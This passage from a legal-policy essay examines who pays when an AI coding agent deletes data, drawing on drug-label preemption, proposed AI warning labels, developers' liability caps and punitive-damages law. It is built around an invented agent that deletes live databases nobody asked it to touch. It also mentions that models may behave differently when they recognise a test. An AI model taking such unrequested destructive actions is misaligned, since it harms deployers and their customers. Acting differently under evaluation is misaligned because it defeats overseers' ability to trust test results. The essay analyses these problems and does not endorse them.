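The US Supreme Court rejected that argument for a brand-name drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The label warned of gangrene but did not rule out the risky injection method the clinic used, and Wyeth knew of at least 20 earlier amputations. The company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court held that a drugmaker is responsible for its label at all times. To escape liability, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the FDA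 would have rejected a stronger warning.

Makers of generic drugs can't strengthen a warning on their own, because their labels must conform to the approved label of the drug they copy (FDA, Federal Register, 2008). In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court therefore held that federal law preempts failure-to-warn claims against generic makers. A patient's right to sue could then depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name or the generic version. FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers update their labels too, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

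*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended the protection to design claims. A jury had awarded Karen Bartlett $21 million after the generic painkiller sulindac caused a reaction that destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind. The Supreme Court overturned the award because Mutual could not lawfully change the drug or its label. The Court rejected the argument that Mutual could have complied with both federal and state law by no longer selling sulindac.

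The Court explained what counts as clear evidence in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about thigh fractures in people who took the bone drug Fosamax. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

The most recent decision concerns the pesticide Roundup. John Durnell said that using it for about 20 years had given him cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) that federal law preempted his claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved the label without such a warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label. The pesticide statute also bars states from imposing labeling requirements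 "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the claim matched the federal ban on misleading or inadequate labels.

*Durnell* does not overrule *Wyeth*. Federal law has no comparable clause for prescription drugs, and the Court did not decide whether Durnell's claim would have failed without one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, whose statutes have similar clauses. But the statutes on over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics expressly preserve state product liability claims, so *Durnell* should help makers of those products much less than it helps Monsanto.

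AI developers have no such protection for their system cards. No federal agency approves the cards, so a developer can strengthen its warnings whenever it likes and can't argue that federal law prevented it. A deployer's contract might forbid it to change the developer's warnings, but unlike the federal rules that bind generic drugmakers, a private contract doesn't override state law.

If Congress created an approved label for AI models with a clause like the pesticide law's, the deployer in the invented case could lose its failure-to-warn claim even if the developer discovered the deletions after the agency approved the label. The deployer would be more likely to keep the claim if the developer could strengthen the warning on its own, as brand-name drugmakers can, or if Congress expressly preserved tort claims. Under the reasoning in *Bartlett*, a ban on changing an approved model without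 permission could also defeat a design claim based on the safer training recipe.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The hypothetical agent's deletions resemble a drug's side effect. The developer knows about them and has measured how often they occur, and customers accept the risk because the agent is useful. A drug's benefits must justify its risks before the FDA approves it, and an agent's design must meet a similar standard under the risk-utility test.

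Disclosures about AI agents could also borrow the placebo comparison from drug labels, which shows how much of the harm would have happened without the drug. Programmers delete databases by mistake too, so a deployer would learn more from an agent's rate of such mistakes if the developer also reported the rate for programmers doing the same jobs. The system cards described earlier mostly compare a model with its predecessors, which helps a customer choose between models but not decide whether to use an agent at all.

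The comparison is weaker on approval. The FDA reviews a drug's trials before it goes on sale, while an AI developer largely chooses its own tests and decides which results to publish. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) observes that companies' system cards differ so much in their sections, metrics and risk categories that customers can hardly compare them. Standardizing the label would do little to fix this unless developers also ran the same tests.

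AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug's active ingredient can stay the same for decades while evidence about it accumulates. OpenAI published system cards for two successive Codex models only seven weeks apart. By the time an incident report reaches the developer, customers may already be using a different model. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes "living" system cards that record updates and remedied hazards across releases, like a software changelog. This record would let a deployer check whether the developer had fixed a tendency or merely stopped mentioning it.

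A drug's side effects vary with the dose and the patient, but an AI agent's behavior depends even more on its setup because the deployer can change what the agent is able to do. A deployer can give an agent access to a live database, switch off its permission prompts, or run 200 copies at once. *Blueprints of Trust* criticizes most system cards for focusing narrowly on the model and omitting the security controls around it, such as isolation and logging. An agent's label would therefore need to list how often a behavior occurs in each of a few typical setups.

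Drug labels treat clinical trials as the better evidence and merely list the reactions that people report later. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognize a test and act differently because of it, so its label should probably give more weight to monitored sessions from ordinary use.

Monitoring also needs a count of how often people use the product. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists better reporting of exposure as one requirement for accurate monitoring. If customers have downloaded a model, nobody may know how often they run it. But a developer that hosts its agent can count every session, so it could publish a more precise usage figure than drug regulators usually have for how many people take a drug.

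### A label for the invented agent

Suppose the developer's two rates came from 10 destructive actions in 200,000 ordinary sessions and 20 in 5,000 sessions designed to provoke them. A short label might read:

| Section | Text |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning | WARNING: LOSS OF DATA. This agent sometimes deletes data that nobody asked it to delete, including live databases. |
| When not to use it | Do not use it to clean up live data unless you have a backup that the agent can't reach. |
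| Precautions | Remove its permission to delete unless the job requires it. If data disappears, stop the agent, restore the backup and report the incident. |
| Ordinary sessions | 10 destructive actions in 200,000 sessions, or 1 in 20,000 (likely range: 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 11,000). |
| Sessions designed to provoke them | 20 in 5,000 sessions, or 1 in 250 (likely range: 1 in 410 to 1 in 160). Most were cleanup jobs. |
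| Limits of the tests | We tested one agent at a time with default permissions. We do not know the rate for teams of agents. |

The advice about cleanup jobs follows from the rates. If a destructive action costs $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $1 for an ordinary session and $80 for a cleanup job that resembles the test sessions. Many cleanup jobs aren't worth $80, and a backup would prevent most of the loss.

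The draft does not use Europe's frequency bands for drug side effects because they would be misleading here. At 1 in 20,000 sessions, destructive actions would count as "very rare", yet the developer's customers would experience about 250 a month. The bands count patients, and the closest equivalent of a patient is a deployer, not a session. A deployer that runs 1,000 sessions a month has about a 45% chance of at least one destructive action in a year, so the same behavior would count as "very common" if the label counted the deployers affected each year.

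A developer also needs a large test to show that a behavior is rare. Suppose it sees no destructive actions and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 sessions. If the rate were exactly 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing none in n sessions would be (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 60,000. The developer therefore needs about 60,000 sessions without a destructive action. Dividing 3 by the rate gives about the same number, a shortcut called the rule of three.

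Even an agent with half that rate would have only about a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 60,000 sessions without a destructive action, so its developer would need a longer test that allowed for a few destructive actions. That could be expensive before release. After release, the hypothetical developer's customers run 60,000 sessions in about nine hours, so the developer could check the label's figure on the first day if its monitoring reliably recognized destructive actions.

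### Proposals for AI labels and incident reports

The closest proposals to a drug label come from health care. According to MIT EECS's *3 Questions*, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie proposed "responsible-use" labels for health care AI systems in 2024 because these systems can invent information, make biased predictions or fail unexpectedly. The labels would list warnings, precautions and adverse reactions. A label suits this setting well because a doctor can read it and decide whether to use the system for a particular patient.

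Developers may not adopt a common label format without some pressure or reward. Mark Sendak, a physician and data scientist who worked on labels for health AI at Duke, wrote in 2022 that most health AI products still had none two years after his team began its effort. This evidence is limited because it predates today's agents and concerns different products.

The Washington Examiner's *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* compares the lack of a warning on AI with the FDA's boxed warning on drugs. The boxed warning is useful because it identifies a particular danger of a particular drug. A single warning for all AI would lack that specificity, as "AI can make mistakes" does.

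The *RISE Act*, a 2025 bill from U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's specification, and clearly document the product's known limitations and failure modes for professionals. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. In 30 days, the invented agent would take about 250 destructive actions. A developer that hosts its agent could warn customers much sooner.

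The bill would go further than the learned-intermediary rule, which lets a drugmaker warn the doctor instead of the patient but can still leave it liable for a defective product. Under the bill, a client could lose a design claim against the developer because of documents that only the professional had read. The immunity probably wouldn't protect the developer in the hypothetical case, since the deployer runs the agent for its own business rather than to provide professional services to a client.

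Other proposals call for collecting reports of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system through which developers and users could report incidents after a model's release, and cites drug and vaccine reporting as precedents. California has since required developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents excludes most database deletions by agents. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes using reports from individual users to evaluate AI systems. Fifty similar reports of deleted databases would suggest a problem with the agent, even if each deployer thought the deletion was its own mistake.

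DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that without such a system, when AI health guidance harms someone, the platform has the only record, users have no channel for reporting the harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Coding agents are somewhat easier to monitor because a deployer usually notices when a database has been deleted and may have its own logs.

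Incident reports alone would still not give a rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring after release draws on usage data as well as incident data. If the invented developer's customers reported 40 destructive actions in a month with 5 million sessions, the reported rate would be 1 in 125,000. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would have been 250 such actions, and customers would have reported only 16% of them. The developer could find many of the others in its logs, but customers might object to it reading their sessions.

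Requiring approval before release would copy the drug system most fully. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of such a regime for the most advanced models, while acknowledging the challenges it would pose for an agency. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), doubt that a simple copy would work, partly because the product to be approved is hard to define. A drug is the same substance in every pharmacy, but an agency that approved the invented agent would have to decide whether its approval covered only the model or also the jobs and permissions that each deployer gives it.

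## Do terms of service and usage policies protect the developer?

A developer's terms of service protect it well against a business that agreed to them, less well against a consumer, and hardly at all against a bystander. But if a bystander wins damages from the developer, the terms may require the deployer to cover those damages. A developer that fraudulently hid a tendency can lose much of this protection. Publishing a deletion rate therefore makes the contract harder to challenge, although it also helps prove what the developer knew.

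### What customers agree to

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make customers responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require users to give an agent oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing its actions. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's new duties for agent users date from September 30, 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make customers "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and forbid them from automatically bypassing the agent's requests for human confirmation.

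Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals who use Claude accept that its actions may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. The customer's plan determines which of the two documents covers the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*.

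A deployer that accepts responsibility for an agent doesn't thereby give up the right to sue over the agent's design. California courts enforce a release of liability for negligence only if the wording is clear and explicit, and none of these clauses mentions the developer's own negligence. A developer can still use them to argue that the deployer should have supervised the agent and shares the fault. The clauses on warranties and damages protect the developer better.

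Anthropic and OpenAI supply their services "as is", meaning without promises about quality. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes one exception by promising that the services will materially match their documentation. According to ConductAtlas, Google's general terms promised "reasonable skill and care" as of May 2026.

The companies also exclude indirect losses, such as a customer's lost profits. Anthropic's business terms and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals list lost data among these losses. Each company then caps its remaining liability. The table applies the caps to a business that pays $2,000 a month and an individual who pays $20. Google's cap comes from a clause that ConductAtlas quotes.

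| Terms | Cap | Amount in the example | Main stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Payments in the previous 12 months | $24,000 | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities |
| Anthropic, business | Fees in the previous 12 months | $24,000 | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, individual | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | None |
| Anthropic, individual | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | None |
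| Google, general | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 | Gross negligence, willful misconduct |

ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows that OpenAI's business terms still excluded gross negligence from their liability cap in August 2026. Anthropic's business cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, even for foreseeable damage, so it would apply to damage from a tendency that Anthropic had already published. OpenAI's business cap limits liability "under the Agreement", so a deployer could argue that it doesn't cover tort claims.

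Most customers also give up their right to a jury. Anthropic's business customers and OpenAI's business and individual customers agree to arbitration, though individuals can opt out of OpenAI's clause within 30 days of opening an account. An arbitrator's award doesn't bind later courts, so a deployer's win may do little to settle the law.

### Warranty disclaimers and limited remedies

Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller of goods disclaim implied warranties by selling them "as is" or by using conspicuous wording that mentions merchantability, which is one reason companies print their disclaimers in capital letters. An express promise is harder to disclaim. Suppose a developer states in its documentation that its agent can edit files only in the current project, and the agent deletes a database elsewhere. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, the deployer could claim that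 the service didn't match its documentation, despite the "as is" disclaimer.

Section 2-719 lets a seller limit what the buyer can recover, for example to a repair or a refund. If that remedy fails of its essential purpose, typically because the seller can't or won't make the repair, the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. A seller can also exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable. The Code presumes that excluding them is unconscionable for personal injuries from consumer goods, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses.

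Like the Code's other rules on sales of goods, these sections may not cover access to a hosted model. Even so, that may not help the deployer much, because courts generally enforce similar disclaimers and caps in service contracts between businesses. In California, a service contract also usually carries no implied warranty of quality, only a duty to use reasonable care. The Code is more likely to apply to a model that customers buy and download, because courts have often treated a copy of a program as goods.

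A deployer can also dispute which losses the terms exclude. Anthropic's business terms exclude indirect damages "including" lost data. The deployer would argue that this covers only indirect data losses, such as sales missed while a database was down, and not the direct cost of rebuilding the database. Anthropic would reply that all lost data counts as indirect under this wording. Courts often interpret ambiguous terms against the company that drafted them, but these terms state that neither side counts as the drafter. OpenAI's business agreement doesn't list data among the excluded losses, so the deployer's argument is stronger there. The liability cap would still apply to the rebuilding costs.

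### When are the terms too one-sided to enforce?

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, the customer must show some unfairness both in the contract's substance and in how the parties made it, such as through a form that nobody could negotiate. Strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship while he slept. Under the caps, a consumer in his position on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The consumer could argue that these sums are trivial compared with the harm an agent can do once it has access to someone's accounts. The developer would answer that nobody charging $20 a month can insure every customer's business dealings. A court might well accept that answer for an unwanted contract. The developer's position is much weaker for physical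 injury, because under the Restatement (Third) such clauses do not defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product.

Businesses seldom persuade courts that a contract term is unconscionable, but a farming company succeeded in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982). It had bought a machine from FMC to sort tomatoes by weight, and the machine couldn't keep up with the harvest. FMC's form contract disclaimed all warranties and excluded consequential losses. A California appeals court refused to enforce either clause, partly because only FMC was in a position to know that the machine was unsuitable. A deployer could make the same argument about an agent whose tendencies only the developer had measured. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had published the measurements, or if the deployer was a large company that had negotiated its own terms.

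### Does hiding a tendency defeat the clause?

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code makes contracts unenforceable if they exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury to others, or violations of law. It matters beyond California because the state's law governs Anthropic's business terms for customers outside Europe and OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States.

Section 1668 also applies to some clauses that only limit damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a company that sold barbecue sauce to Trader Joe's accused its manufacturer of trying to take over the business with a copy of the sauce. Their contract excluded damages for lost profits. California's supreme court held that section 1668 forbids a clause that limits damages for willful injury, even if the clause doesn't remove liability completely. But parties may limit damages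 for a breach of contract that violates no other legal duty.

Ordinary negligence is not on section 1668's list, so proof that the developer knew about a tendency isn't enough. Knowing that one session in 20,000 will go wrong is not the same as willfully injuring this deployer. A fraud claim is more promising, but the deployer would have to show that the developer misled it about something important and that the deployer would otherwise have acted differently.

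In the invented case, the developer published both deletion rates, so a fraud claim would probably fail. The result could change if it had published only the ordinary rate while knowing that the agent was 80 times as likely to delete something in the kind of job this deployer bought it for. A true statement can be fraudulent if what it omits makes it misleading. A developer that had found destructive behavior but told customers it had found none would be in a worse position. A developer that never ran the tests may have been careless, but it would have had no findings to conceal.

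Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The exceptions in OpenAI's business terms and Google's general terms expressly cover it. In 2007, California's supreme court refused to enforce a release for gross negligence after a girl drowned at a city-run camp. A deployer could ask a court to extend that reasoning to Anthropic's cap. A developer that measured a tendency, published it and worked to reduce it has shown at least some care. The deployer would have a much better argument if the developer had ignored repeated reports of the same deletion when a one-day fix was available.

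### Is deleted data property?

Even without a cap, the economic loss rule may limit a business to claims under its contract. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), a truck bounced so violently that its owner couldn't use it normally in his haulage business. California's supreme court let him recover lost profits because White Motor had breached its warranty, but said that strict liability in tort would not have covered them. A deployer whose contract disclaims most warranties may therefore have neither a useful warranty nor a tort claim.

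The deployer can avoid the rule if deleting its data counts as damaging its property. Much of the case law on that question comes from insurance disputes. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a mistake during a software update wiped out a company's database. A California appeals court held that the company had suffered no "direct physical loss", because nothing tangible had been damaged. A federal court in Arizona had decided in 2000 that the loss of a computer system's programming after a power cut was physical damage.

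New York's highest court took a broader view in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), holding that electronic records can be the subject of a claim for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying someone else's property. Conversion requires an intentional act, so the decision doesn't settle whether careless deletion counts as property damage. But the court's comparison of electronic records with paper ones is persuasive. A court that would compensate a business for shredded files has little reason to treat deleted ones differently, although it could limit the damages if the business had kept no backup.

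Some states add another obstacle. In *Grams v. Milk Products* (2005), Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a tort claim by farmers whose calves had done poorly, and in some cases died, on a milk substitute. The calves were separate property from the milk substitute, but their health was what the farmers had bargained for. A Wisconsin court might likewise reject a deployer's tort claim if an agent it bought to maintain its database damaged that database.

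A fraud claim can avoid the economic loss rule as well as the cap. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its clutches met the agreed specification. The California Supreme Court let the helicopter maker sue for fraud even though its losses were purely financial.

### Bystanders and indemnities

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The deployer's customers never accepted the developer's liability cap or arbitration clause, so they can bring a negligence or product liability claim in court and seek their full loss. But the economic loss rule may still block their claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied recovery to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the surrounding neighborhood, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged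 their property. If deleted records aren't property, the deployer's customers may be denied recovery for the same reason.

If the customers do win, the developer will rely on its indemnity, the deployer's promise to cover the cost of certain claims by other people. OpenAI's business customers must cover claims related to their own applications, their content, or use that breaks the agreement. Anthropic's business customers must cover claims related to data they provide or to use that violates its policies. A deployer that skipped a required review of its agent's actions might therefore both break the terms and trigger the indemnity. OpenAI's individual users give no indemnity, but Anthropic's consumer terms require individuals to cover claims related to their use of the service or to the service's actions.

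Neither company's liability cap applies to the indemnities that business customers give. The developers give uncapped indemnities in return, but only for intellectual property claims. The developer may therefore have to pay if an agent copies a stranger's code, but the deployer may have to pay if the agent deletes that code.

The deployer can argue that a claim about a deletion relates to the agent's behavior and not to the data it deleted. The indemnity in Anthropic's terms also doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. In California, an indemnity that doesn't mention the developer's own negligence usually won't cover harm that the developer actively and carelessly caused, and neither business indemnity mentions the developer's negligence. Evidence that the developer released the agent despite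 having a safer training recipe would help the deployer make this last argument, even if that evidence couldn't lift the liability cap.

### Can a developer forbid unsupervised use?

A usage policy can help a developer argue that the customer misused the product. But under American product law, makers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and they can hardly call a use unforeseeable if they advertise it. Anthropic has promoted its auto mode to Claude Code users who want to start a large task and walk away. If a developer sells an agent for overnight work and also requires customers to review everything it does, a court will probably give the requirement less weight than the advertisement.

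A restriction's credibility also depends on how much work it takes to follow. If a person needed five minutes to review each of the hypothetical deployer's 1,000 monthly sessions, the reviews would take about 83 hours a month. Few companies would buy a labor-saving agent on that condition. Google's rule against using its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in health care or transportation, is more credible because customers can follow it and still get most of what they paid for.

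In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar attempt to make users responsible for checking an AI system. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it treated as an expression of Google's own business activities. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. An American court may give such arguments more weight, since OpenAI's warnings helped to defeat a defamation claim in *Walters*.

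Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of summaries and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The calculation assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. He also describes a 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that another page of its website stated the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why the passenger should have known which page to trust.

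The German ruling concerned answers that Google publishes to everyone, not a negotiated contract, so it does not decide whether a liability cap is valid. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to agents, because a user can check an answer before relying on it but can't check a deletion in advance unless the agent asks first. Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms not to rely on Claude's actions without independently confirming their accuracy, but this does little to help a user whose files have already been deleted.

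### Who pays for the deleted database?

Suppose the deployer in the invented case paid the developer $24,000 over the past year. The agent costs the deployer $400,000, and the deployer's customers lose records worth another $300,000. Assume that a court finds the developer negligent and nobody else at fault, and that the cap applies to the deployer's claim.

| Situation | Most the developer pays | Least the deployer bears |
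|---|---|---|
| The records are property, and the indemnity covers the customers' claims | $24,000 | $676,000 |
| The records are property, but the indemnity doesn't cover the customers' claims | $324,000 | $376,000 |
| The records aren't property, and the deployer must compensate its customers under its contracts with them | $24,000 | $676,000 |
| The records are property, but the developer fraudulently hid the deletion rate | $700,000 | $0 |

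The developer would pay the deployer less than $24,000, and perhaps nothing if the clause on lost data excludes the whole loss. In the third situation, the deployer might have capped its liability to its customers, who would then bear most of the $300,000.

These caps also reduce what the developer gains from a safer agent. Herbosch starts from the premise that a company may skip a safety measure if it costs more than the claims it would prevent. If five deletions a month each cost a deployer $400,000, the safer recipe would prevent $18 million in losses a year, three times the $6 million retraining cost assumed earlier. With every claim capped at $24,000, the recipe would save the developer only about $1.1 million a year in liability to deployers. The developer would then need another reason to retrain the agent, such as claims from bystanders or the fear of losing customers.

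## When does releasing a model despite a known tendency justify punitive damages?

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. The claimant usually has to prove that the developer consciously disregarded other people's rights or safety, so releasing a model with a known tendency isn't enough by itself. A developer that tested its model, published the results and worked on the problem has good evidence against conscious disregard. The developer's position is much weaker if its leaders overrode warnings or told customers something that the tests contradicted.

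### What California requires

California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, but not for breach of contract. A deployer whose only good claim is for breach of warranty therefore can't get punitive damages. The claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

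Of malice, oppression and fraud, malice best fits the release of a model with a known tendency. It includes "despicable conduct" that a defendant carries on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", even if the defendant didn't intend to hurt anyone. Oppression requires cruel and unjust hardship, which few people would see in a deleted database. Fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation or concealment, which is hard to prove against a developer that published its model's deletion rates.

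The harm must be probable, not just possible. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that drunk driving can amount to malice if the driver consciously disregarded its probable dangerous consequences. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so "probable" can't mean more likely than not on any one trip. This helps a claimant whose session had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of going wrong. But the analogy is weaker for a coding agent, because it does useful work and mostly puts data at risk, while a drunk driver risks lives for no good reason.

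The claimant must also show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the wrongdoing, or knowingly kept an unfit employee. The notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* require clear and convincing evidence of this too. A managing agent is someone whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy, regardless of title. The researcher who measured the deletions probably wouldn't qualify, but an executive who read the results and approved the release probably would. The rule about unfit employees doesn't help the claimant, because a model isn't an employee.

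### Florida's threshold

Florida's statute also requires clear and convincing evidence, but the evidence must show intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which looks easier to prove than malice. In product cases, however, Florida's supreme court has required a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in an appeal. A deleted database seldom endangers anyone's life, so the deployer in the invented case would probably not win punitive damages in Florida.

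The Chamber also argues that Florida courts typically refuse punitive damages if the product met industry standards. A developer would struggle to use that argument because no industry standard sets an acceptable deletion rate for coding agents.

Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times the compensation or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a policymaker at the company actually knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and highly likely to injure someone. In the invented case, with compensation of $400,000, the limit would be $1.2 million, or $2 million if both conditions were proved.

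### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), Ira Gore sued BMW for selling him a repainted car as new. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, after he presented evidence that BMW had sold 983 refinished cars as new nationwide. Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive, at 500 times Gore's loss. It considered how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the award to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. Juries were also unpredictable, as another Alabama jury had awarded no punitive damages in a similar case against BMW.

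In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003; edited reprint in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*), the Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation. It set no fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would survive, and that a ratio above four to one might be close to the constitutional limit. If the compensation is already substantial, the Constitution may allow only about the same amount in punitive damages.

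| Ratio | Punitive award on $400,000 | Likely view on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $400,000 | Safest, and possibly the limit if the court considers $400,000 substantial |
| 4 to 1 | $1.6 million | Close to the line |
| 9 to 1 | $3.6 million | Vulnerable unless the conduct was very reprehensible |
| 60 to 1 | $24 million | Almost certainly excessive |

A jury could reach the last figure by multiplying the deployer's loss by 60, the number of serious deletions the agent makes in a year at five a month. *State Farm* forbids that kind of calculation because the other victims might not have valid claims. The other deletions can still help show how deliberate the developer's conduct was. The loss is economic, which favors the developer because courts treat physical harm as more reprehensible.

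An essay on the decision, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, objects that compensation is a poor guide to the size of award needed to punish and deter. If only 16% of the agent's victims recovered damages, each successful claimant would have to receive 6.25 times its loss for the developer to pay for all the harm. That would mean $2.1 million in punitive damages on top of the $400,000 in compensation. If only 5% recovered, the punitive award would have to be $7.6 million, a ratio of 19 to 1 that would probably not survive an appeal.

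### What Ford's cost report proved

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972, a Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

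In Ford's crash tests, the tank was punctured at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a 34 to 38 mile-per-hour collision with a car the size of the one that hit Gray. Harley Copp, who had been in charge of the tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and the cheap fixes, and went ahead to save money. Two engineers had told Copp that they were powerless to change the design, which supported the inference that the decision came from above them.

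The jury also saw exhibit 125, a cost report that managers had discussed in April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car. Ford's engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer or a bladder to the tanks, at $4 to $8 per car. The delay would save $10.9 million. The report helped to prove that managers knew about the tests, the available protection and the savings from delay. It didn't prove that Ford had calculated that paying for burn deaths was cheaper than preventing them. It concerned a proposed federal safety standard and covered many Ford models, and the passages the court quoted contained no dollar value for a life. The court based its conclusion that Ford had balanced lives against profits on the evidence as a whole, including Copp's testimony.

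People often confuse exhibit 125 with the "Pinto memo", which did put a value on human life. According to WardsAuto, the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally, was meant for regulators and did not discuss tort liability.

An AI developer could easily have a document like exhibit 125. In the invented case, it might be a spreadsheet comparing the safer recipe's $3.75 million monthly saving with the 150,000 sessions that would go unfinished. Making that comparison can't be malicious in itself, because jurors have to make the same one under the risk-utility test. Ford's difficulty was that the fixes cost less than 1% of the car's $2,000 target price and would have protected people from burning to death. The safer recipe, by contrast, reduces the agent's completed tasks by 3% and mostly protects data.

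A claimant would also face a harder test today than in *Grimshaw*. In 1987, the legislature required clear and convincing evidence, which the *Grimshaw* court had refused to do, and added "despicable" and "willful" to the statute's definition of malice.

### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest recent example, because it concerned an automated system whose maker had disclosed its limits. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

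In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes evidence that made those instructions look weak. Elon Musk had claimed that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. A 2016 promotional video, which turned out to be staged, said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

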